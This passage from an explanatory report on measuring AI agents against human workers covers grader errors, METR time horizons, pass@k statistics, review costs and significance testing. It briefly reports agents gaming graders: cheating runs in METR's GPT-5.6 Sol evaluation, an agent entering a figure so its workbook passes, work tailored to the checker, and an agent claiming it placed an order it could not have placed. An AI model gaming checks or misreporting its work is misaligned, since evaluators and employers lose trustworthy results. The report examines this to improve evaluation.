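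METR (2026) shows how much this can matter. In June it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent would complete half the time. METR found enough cheating that the answer depended mainly on how to count it:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
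| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

An employer wants the work done and would naturally count runs in which the agent cheated as failures, but this may understate what the agent could have done had it tried honestly. Excluding these runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often agents cheat, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

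### False failures

Graders also reject good work, and the clearest case is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and concluded that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. The share is high because of how the tasks were chosen, so it shouldn't be applied to the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, the faulty tasks, about 82 in number, would make up 16% of the whole set.

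Contamination can hide the fact that a test requires details missing from the task description. A programmer working only from the description cannot know, for example, what name the original repair gave to a function, and so can fail even with a repair that works. A model that remembers the original repair from training will use the right name and pass. A rising score on such tasks may therefore reflect little besides memory. OpenAI decided that the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing leading models.

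False failures don't simply cancel false passes. Let s be the share of attempts that are truly successful, a the share of good work that the grader rejects, and b the share of bad work that it accepts. The measured score is then

measured score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

If a grader passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 10% of successful ones, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 18%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%. An accountant with a true success rate of 90% and an agent with a rate of 70% would score 82% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same.

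The ranking can change when the checker's error rates differ between the agent and the accountant, which is likely when one of them tailors its work to the checker. Suppose the accountant succeeds on 75% of tasks and none of the failures pass. The agent succeeds on 70%, but a fifth of its failures pass, so it scores 76% and appears slightly better than the accountant.

### Reading the records and scoring again

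The main remedy is to read the records of what the agents did. The careful workbook and the careless one can get the same score, but the run record shows the agent typing in the $210. Reviewers should sample both passes and failures, and look more closely at surprising results, such as an agent finishing a ten-hour task in two minutes.

Finding the error in a failed run is slow work because its effect may not be visible until many steps later. In Hu and colleagues' data on failed runs, the median gap was 17 steps. In 60% of the cases where the error was visible in the record at all, the first clear sign came at the last step. One agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 and reported at step 43 that it had placed the usual order.

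When readers find a fault in the grader, the tester should repair it and score the stored work again. If the fault is in the task description, rescoring isn't enough, and both sides need a fresh attempt or the tester must drop the task. A tester who can't repair a judge but knows its error rates can correct the average by turning the formula around:

s = (measured score − b) / (1 − a − b).

Hu and colleagues' judge rejected a quarter of the successful work and accepted none of the failed work. Dividing the 18.75% success rate it reported by 0.75 therefore gives 25%, which matches the humans' figure. This correction is exact only because the judge's error rate was measured on the same 80 tasks. For a new agent it would be a guess, since the judge rejected 20% of Qwen's successful work and 27% of EvoCUA's.

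Rescoring has to cover every agent and every person in the comparison. A developer has a strong incentive to investigate its own agent's failures, but little reason to investigate the agent's passes or the failures of the accountant it is compared with. If the developer rechecks only its agent's failures and reverses five false ones out of 100 attempts, the agent gains five percentage points on the accountant without having done better work.

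## Turning runs into scores

Suppose an agent attempts September's reconciliation eight times, and a reliable grader passes six of the workbooks. A tester could truthfully score these runs as 75%, 100% or about 21%.

### Four ways to count

The completion rate is the share of attempts that meet the task's full success criterion, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Partial credit, which gave the careless workbook 80%, can't show how many tasks were finished. An average of 80% could come from an agent that earns full marks on 80% of its tasks and nothing on the rest, or from one that gets 80% of every task right and finishes none.

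Two other measures describe several attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With n runs and c successes, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals zero if b is larger than a. For eight runs and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four. Only two runs failed, so no group consists entirely of failures, and pass@4 is 100%. The six successes form 15 groups, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

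Raising 0.75 to the fourth power instead gives 32%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Even when the other estimate is 100%, four new attempts can all fail, which happens about once in 256 times if the agent's true completion rate is 75%.

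On a benchmark with many tasks, the tester has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its attempts. It passed 44% of the tasks in all eight runs and 87% in at least one. If it had had the same 69% chance on every task, it would have passed only 0.69⁸, or 5%, of them in all eight runs. The actual share is far higher because the agent almost always completes some tasks and seldom completes others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the rule that pass^k equals the single-run rate to the power k when runs are independent, which holds for one task but not for an average over tasks of different difficulty.

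Agents with the same completion rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. On the same benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of their attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none in all eight. With more runs, the gap between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once and the share it completes every time can become very large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B completed 52% of its attempts, succeeding at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%.

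### Choosing the figure

The completion rate suits a firm that hands over a task once and uses whatever comes back. If the agent will handle the same kind of refund hundreds of times without supervision, pass^k is more relevant. Pass@k is useful when attempts are inexpensive to run and there is a way to identify a successful one, such as a thorough set of tests for a small program. It also suits assessments of dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can keep trying.

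The choice can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Its published counts give these shares of tasks:

| Model | Passed at least once in eight | Passed all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

Grok comes first in one column and Opus in the other. The differences are only a few tasks, but that is enough to change which model a bank would buy. According to the paper, pass^k predicts future attempts only if those attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed, so a product update could make the figure obsolete.

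A comparison unfairly favors people if it credits them with every task that any of five practitioners solved, and unfairly favors the agent if it sets the agent's best of k attempts against a person's single attempt. For example, an agent with a 40% chance of success on each of three independent attempts succeeds at least once on 78% of tasks, so it appears to beat accountants who complete 70% on their only attempt. With three independent attempts, the accountants would reach 97%.

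A security study shows the same mismatch between two kinds of agent. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three agents on GPT-5 and ran each three times on 30 hacking challenges. They ran Claude Code, with Opus 4.5, only once per challenge because of usage limits. The main results table counts a challenge as solved if any run succeeded, and all four agents score 19. Averaged over single runs, the three GPT-5 agents solved 50%, 56% and 59% of the challenges, while Claude Code solved 63%. From the simplest design to the most elaborate, the GPT-5 agents solved 12, 14 and 16 challenges in all three runs, a clear improvement that isn't visible in their identical scores of 19.

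A good selector can close part of the gap between one attempt and the best of several. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose among an agent's candidate runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on a set of bioinformatics tasks. Developers whose product includes such a selector can fairly report the higher figure if they count the extra runs in the product's costs.

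### Do errors compound?

The earlier twenty-step calculation used the simplest model of a long task, in which n independent steps, each with probability p of success, all succeed with probability pⁿ. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that even with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. People often cite calculations like this as proof that agents can't do long tasks.

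The sum gives the probability of making no mistakes, which equals the probability of success only if every mistake is fatal. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the agent repairs five out of six errors before they become fatal, and about 60% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, even though the error rate is unchanged.

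These probabilities are illustrative. In the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents completed the task only 30.5% of the time after making a first mistake. Recovery depended on the task and on the feedback the environment gave. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but could correct them using error messages and test results, while agents operating a computer more often noticed a mistake but failed to recover from it. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent will find it easier to fix a total that doesn't balance than a plausible entry in the wrong account.

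Errors also tend to cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For a given average accuracy, clustering can increase the share of flawless runs. If one run in ten gets half its steps wrong and the other nine contain no errors, the average accuracy per step is 95% and 90% of runs are flawless. If errors were independent at the same average accuracy, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of twenty-step runs would be flawless.

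Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Better checking could therefore have prevented many of these failures. Since the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

Toby Ord proposed a version of pⁿ that uses time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls during a task.

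Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a run. For example, an agent might have a 1% risk of failure per step on half its tasks and a 10% risk on the other half, and never repair an error. Overall, 37% of its runs would fail in the first ten steps, 25% of the remaining runs would fail in the next ten, and 17% of those still remaining would fail in the ten after that. The risk appears to fall because the runs on difficult tasks drop out early, although no individual run gets safer. Repeated runs of each task help to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, no model showed a clear fall in risk, though the analysis rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

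### The cost of a usable result

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* puts the average cost of a task at $24.79 for a human worker and at $0.94 or $2.39 for an agent, depending on the model. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone may still have to check the agent's work. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of checking would cost $10, more than four times the cost of the more expensive agent.

A better measure is cost per successful task, meaning everything spent on a batch of tasks, failures included, divided by the number of usable results. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software work, calculates the human part as the time spent on reviews plus the time spent on rework, weighted by the probability that the reviewer rejects the output. If a person repairs or redoes every rejected piece of work, the formula is

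cost per usable result = cost of the run + cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of repair

where p is the share of runs that are usable as they stand. Replacing dollars with minutes gives the time per usable result.

Two hypothetical agents reconcile accounts. An accountant who costs $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check a workbook and an hour to redo a faulty one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
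| Cost of one run | $1 | $6 |
| Usable as it stands | 50% | 90% |
| Run cost per success, ignoring people | $2.00 | $6.67 |
| Checking | $15 | $15 |
| Redoing, averaged over all runs | $30 | $6 |
| Total per usable reconciliation | $46 | $27 |
| Accountant's time per usable reconciliation | 45 minutes | 21 minutes |

Agent A is cheaper per run, and still cheaper when the tester divides the total cost of its runs by the number of successes. It becomes much more expensive once the firm counts the accountant's time.

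The figures in the table are based on the accountant catching every faulty workbook. If one in five slips through, Agent A delivers 10 bad reconciliations per 100 and Agent B delivers 2. Agent A's recorded cost also falls, from $46 to $40, because nobody redoes the undetected failures. According to *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a cost per solved task is only as reliable as the verification behind it. In one of that paper's cases, a calculation put a circuit's distortion at a few percent, while the full spectrum showed about 41%. The paper also recommends that testers report the success rate, the cost of a failure, the token budget, the size of the model and the treatment of invalid runs alongside the cost.

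*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how to weigh time saved against missed errors without deciding in advance how much an error matters. The method divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors that get through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves 18/0.03, or 600, minutes per extra error. The tool is worth using if an error takes less than ten hours to fix later. A firm can usually judge that more easily than it can choose between two scores.

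Checking time also depends on how much the checker trusts the agent. Lijo had AI reviewers check short financial briefs containing nine figures and told some that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value. These reviewers checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, while reviewers who knew the true rate missed none. The experiment did not test people, but an accountant who has seen fifty clean workbooks in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

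On OpenAI's GDPval, models save much less time once experts check their work. Lijo quotes OpenAI's announcement that leading models can do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a workflow in which an expert tries the model, reviews the output and does the task themselves if the output isn't good enough. The tasks take an expert about seven hours, and a review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. With this workflow, the speed-up for GPT-5 fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. That range is out of date because newer models fail less often. But Lijo calculates that reviewing every output would have limited the speed-up to about 3.6 times even if every output had been good, and a better model raises that limit only if its work is also quicker to review. Neither figure accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

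### Quality on completed tasks

A tester who measures quality or speed only on the tasks an agent completes leaves out the agent's worst work. Suppose Agent C completes 30 of 100 tasks, all of them easy, and graders give the results an average of 90 points. Agent D completes the same 30 tasks with an average of 95, and another 60 harder ones with an average of 80. Agent D's average across its completed tasks is 85, lower than Agent C's 90, although Agent D completed three times as many tasks and averaged higher on the 30 that both completed.

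Giving unfinished tasks zero points corrects the order, since Agent C then scores 27 and Agent D scores 76.5. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives zero to operations research plans that break a hard constraint. But this rule assumes that all failed work is worthless. A half-finished reconciliation might save an accountant some time, while one that has overwritten the ledger has negative value. The tester should therefore publish the completion rate and the quality of completed work beside any combined score.

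Comparing agents and people only on tasks that both completed helps show who does better where both can do the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on such tasks. The restriction avoids crediting an agent with speed for giving up early. But it also excludes every task on which the agent failed and a person would have had to start again, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much time a firm would save.

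### Runs, tasks and people

A study's result depends on which agent runs, tasks and human participants it happens to include. Collecting more data on one of these does little to reduce the uncertainty from the other two.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between runs. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and at two settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was set to zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then looked in a single file in one run and searched a whole directory in the other. Only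 the second run ended in a correct repair. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

All those runs give a precise score for these 500 tasks. They can't show how the agent would do on 500 others. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two parts with the formula

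variance of the score = (V + Q/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs per task. V measures how much the agent's true chance of success differs between tasks, and Q the average variation between runs of the same task. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. In their example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V = 1/12 and Q = 1/6. The formula then gives:

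| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

A tester with a budget of 400 runs who wants results that generalize to this kind of work should run 400 tasks once each, though estimating pass^k still requires repeated runs. The usual mistake is to run 20 tasks 20 times each and calculate the standard error as if there were 400 separate tasks. In a simulation of that design, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points when they accounted for the grouping of runs by task and 2.5 when they ignored it.

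A perfect record can mislead. If an agent succeeds in all eight of its runs, the simplest formula gives a standard error of zero, but an agent that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive successes.

The grouping matters even more for human baselines, which usually involve few tasks. If twelve people each attempt the same four tasks, the study has 48 results, but results on the same task resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures how much, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results within each task. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative is

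48 / (1 + (12 − 1) × 0.5) = 48 / 6.5, or about 7.

At a completion rate of 60%, treating the 48 results as independent gives an interval of about 14 percentage points either way. Correcting for the similarity between results on the same task widens it to about 35. Recruiting more people would barely help, since a thousand people on these four tasks would be equivalent to only about 8 independent observations. Giving each of the twelve people a separate set of four tasks, 48 in all, would help much more, although results from the same person also tend to be alike.

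### Comparing on the same tasks

Difficult tasks usually lower everyone's score, so a tester can remove much of the variation between tasks by having the agent and the people attempt the same ones. The tester then averages the difference in their scores across tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, and a different accountant attempts each task once. Both succeed on 68 tasks, only the agent on 12, only the accountant on 2, and neither on 18. The agent's completion rate is 80% and the accountants' is 70%. If the tester treats the two rates as though they came from separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +22 percentage points. Calculating the interval from the per-task differences narrows it to +3 to +17 points, which is good evidence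 that the agent did better.

With repeated runs and with people who attempt several tasks, it is easier to find the interval by resampling:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw people in the same way.
3. Keep the human results for the drawn people on the drawn tasks, counting a result twice if its task or person came up twice. Keep all the agent's runs on the drawn tasks.
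4. Calculate the difference between agent and people.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) follows the task part of this procedure. The study ran each of its 40 tasks three times under every condition, calculated differences per task, and resampled the tasks 10,000 times. Li and colleagues likewise kept all 20 runs of a business task together. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 completed 66.5% and 65.4% of attempts, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, so even 507 tasks with 20 runs each did not establish which was better overall. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also resamples whole groups of related results. However, no method can make up for having too few tasks. Resampling four tasks with replacement gives only 35 distinct combinations,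 so an interval based on four tasks deserves little trust.

Comparing many agents also raises the risk of a false positive. If eleven agents are all exactly as good as the accountants, eleven independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 43% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The library corrects for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gets the paired and grouped estimates from a single statistical model that also handles any number of competitors.

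### Why "no significant difference" isn't parity

A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose an agent completes 4 percentage points fewer tasks than accountants, with a 95% interval from −24 to +16. It would be a mistake to report this non-significant difference as evidence that the agent matches professionals, because the result is also compatible with an agent that is 24 points worse. If non-significance counted as parity, smaller studies would be more likely to find parity where a difference exists.

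A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim. Before the study, the tester sets a margin, the largest loss of performance that the user would accept in return for the agent's other advantages. The agent passes only if the whole 95% interval lies above that loss. With a margin of 5 percentage points, some invented results would come out as follows:

| Agent minus accountants | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
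|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −24 to +16 | No | No |
| +1 | −3 to +5 | No | Yes |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes, agent worse | Yes |
| +9 | +2 to +16 | Yes, agent better | Yes |

In the third row, the agent is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the firm said it would tolerate. To claim that the two are equivalent, a tester also needs an upper limit, so the whole interval must lie between −5 and +5.

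The margin has to be based on the consequences of failure. Five extra failures per hundred may be acceptable for draft reconciliations that an accountant will check, but not for payroll. The margin also has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who has already seen a lower limit of −6 can find reasons to set the margin at 7.

Such tests need many tasks. Suppose the agent and the accountants are equally good, and that on 20% of tasks exactly one side succeeds. With one attempt per side, a study needs about 630 tasks for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 5 points. That is nearly three times the 220 tasks OpenAI uses to score GDPval. At a margin of 10 points, the study would need about 160 tasks. Multiple runs per task would reduce these numbers somewhat.

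Careless testing can also help an agent pass, because random grading errors and unmotivated accountants can make a weaker agent look closer to the human standard than it is. Such grading errors usually count against the agent in a study meant to show that it is better, but they help it in a non-inferiority test. The tester should therefore confirm, before comparing anyone, that the grader can tell a careful workbook from a careless one.

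## Measuring agents in human working time

A completion rate of 60% means little to a reader who hasn't seen the tasks. The research organisation METR instead expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work, which it calls the time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

### From stopwatch to horizon

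The method needs tasks of very different lengths. According to METR, the tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026 range from one second to more than 20 hours. The suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that about four attempts per task is typical. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean suits data in which one person often takes several times as long as another,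 because a single very slow worker affects it less than the ordinary average.

Next, the agent attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable agent has a larger α. The slope β is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is h = 2^(α/β). At 80% the logit is ln 4, or 1.386, which gives

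80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is ten hours. Then 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings shorter. That is a factor of about five, which makes it two hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
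| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The top row is the relevant one for unsupervised payroll, but it is also the least reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

Many of the tasks are variations on each other, so METR sorts them into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

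### What a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean

The hours in a ten-hour time horizon measure how long a person would take, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The ten hours also refer to a single long task rather than the total for many small ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could split them up.

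A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours is likely to pass some ten-hour tasks consistently and fail others consistently, rather than have an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across the whole data set. If runs were independent and METR's curve were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. This helps a firm with repetitive work, because it can find out which tasks the model reliably completes.

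The hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. The maintainers mentioned earlier, working on their own repository, were 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors. Four issues are too few to establish that this ratio holds generally, but if it did, ten contractor hours would be about half an hour to two hours of an insider's time.

Finally, a time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that agents can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and agents did worse when METR graded their work holistically. METR has found that horizons are growing similarly in other fields, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

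In some fields the measure may not work at all, because it depends on longer tasks being harder for agents. METR found little connection between human time and agents' success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found only a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Bookkeeping could easily be similar. Typing 500 receipts into a ledger takes a person all day but is easy for an agent, while the agent might fail to decide what to do about one odd receipt that an experienced accountant could resolve in five minutes.

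### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Using the original suite of 170 tasks, METR found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then new, had a horizon of a little under an hour.

In January 2026, METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, added 73, revised 53, and moved the tests to different software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The change altered the estimates for models that had not themselves changed:

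| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The older models' time horizons shrank and the newer ones' grew, so progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the three oldest models kept their old estimates, which makes this a weaker check.

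METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents passed almost everything. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. When an agent rarely fails, there is little evidence of where its limit lies. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and in May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, and it ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

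The November update introduced new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. In January, Cotra guessed a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, then decided in March that this was much too conservative. The January guess now looks fairly accurate, although the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks.

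If an agent's slope stays at 0.6, its 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time about eight months after they first complete half of them, and 99% of the time after more than two years.

The update also included work that is harder to score, and the models did less well on it. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a program can check success, as in coding and mathematics. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

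Work that can't be scored as a pass or a fail is difficult to express in hours, because the formula depends on those scores. In a month-end close, matching payments to a bank statement has a checkable result, but an estimate of how many customers will never pay their invoices can't be checked until the next year at the earliest. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent would make that estimate.

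### Whose hours they are

METR's contractors appear well qualified from their credentials. They averaged five years' experience, and METR says most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. Those who did the software tasks had more experience than those who did the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, however, METR used an expert's estimate of the human time instead of the average of successful attempts, because nobody had attempted the task or too few people had succeeded. This was usual for long tasks, which matter most for the newest agents. Contractors had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

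METR checked how accurate its task times were, using tasks with several successful attempts and tasks with both an estimate and a measurement. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or thirty-two. By the same model, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

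These errors don't simply average out, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if somebody overestimated it. The longest tasks therefore probably take less time than their labels indicate, and an agent that completes them gets credit for more human working time than they require. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

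### What happens when human failures count

METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. It excludes them from the human times because many failures had little to do with the task's difficulty. A contractor who gives up after forty minutes hasn't shown how long the task takes. The exclusion makes sense because METR wants the times to reflect the task rather than the contractor.

The phrase "a task that takes a person eight hours" is misleading because the eight hours come only from people who completed the task, and on many of the longer tasks most human attempts failed. For agents, every failed run lowers the measured success rate. Counting the contractors' failures in the same way gives them a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours.

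On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. Taken at face value, this result meant o3 had already drawn level with the skilled professionals who set the scale, though a reader of METR's chart might have thought it was still several doublings short of a working day. The result doesn't show that o3 was as good as a professional programmer, because the professionals were contractors who could abandon a task that an employee would have to finish.

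An employer would rather know how often an agent succeeds compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. A human-relative horizon measures this more directly, as the task length at which the agent and the people succeed equally often, counting the failures of both. Suppose the agent from the first example, with its ten-hour horizon and slope of 0.6, is compared with three invented groups of people whose success falls more slowly with task length, at a slope of 0.3. The third column gives the human-relative horizon for each group. The agent succeeds more often than the group on tasks shorter than this and less often on longer ones.

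| People | Their 50% horizon | Length at which both sides are equal | Success rate at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors who often give up | 1.5 hours | 67 hours | 16% |
| Better-motivated contractors | 8 hours | 12.5 hours | 45% |
| Specialists | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 77% |

The agent is the same in every row, so a human-relative horizon is only as reliable as the human baseline behind it. METR collected its human data to measure tasks, and its contractors' failure rate is a poor guide to how often an employee would fail. Based on the first row, a developer could also truthfully announce that the agent matches people on 67-hour tasks, even though both fail about five times out of six. Testers should therefore publish the success rates along with the crossing point.

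Kinniment and colleagues compare models directly with skilled people on some of their tasks, and find that the models usually match or beat the people tested on coding and optimisation.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models and the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. They estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

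The result is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks at the two ends of that stretch are about equally hard for agents. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise by predicting results on task families they had held back. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

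The human times may be part of the cause. On short tasks, the contractors METR recorded spent much of their time reading instructions and working out how to submit, so these times may reflect that overhead as much as the difficulty of the problem. This is a guess, and the mix of tasks at each length could matter as much.

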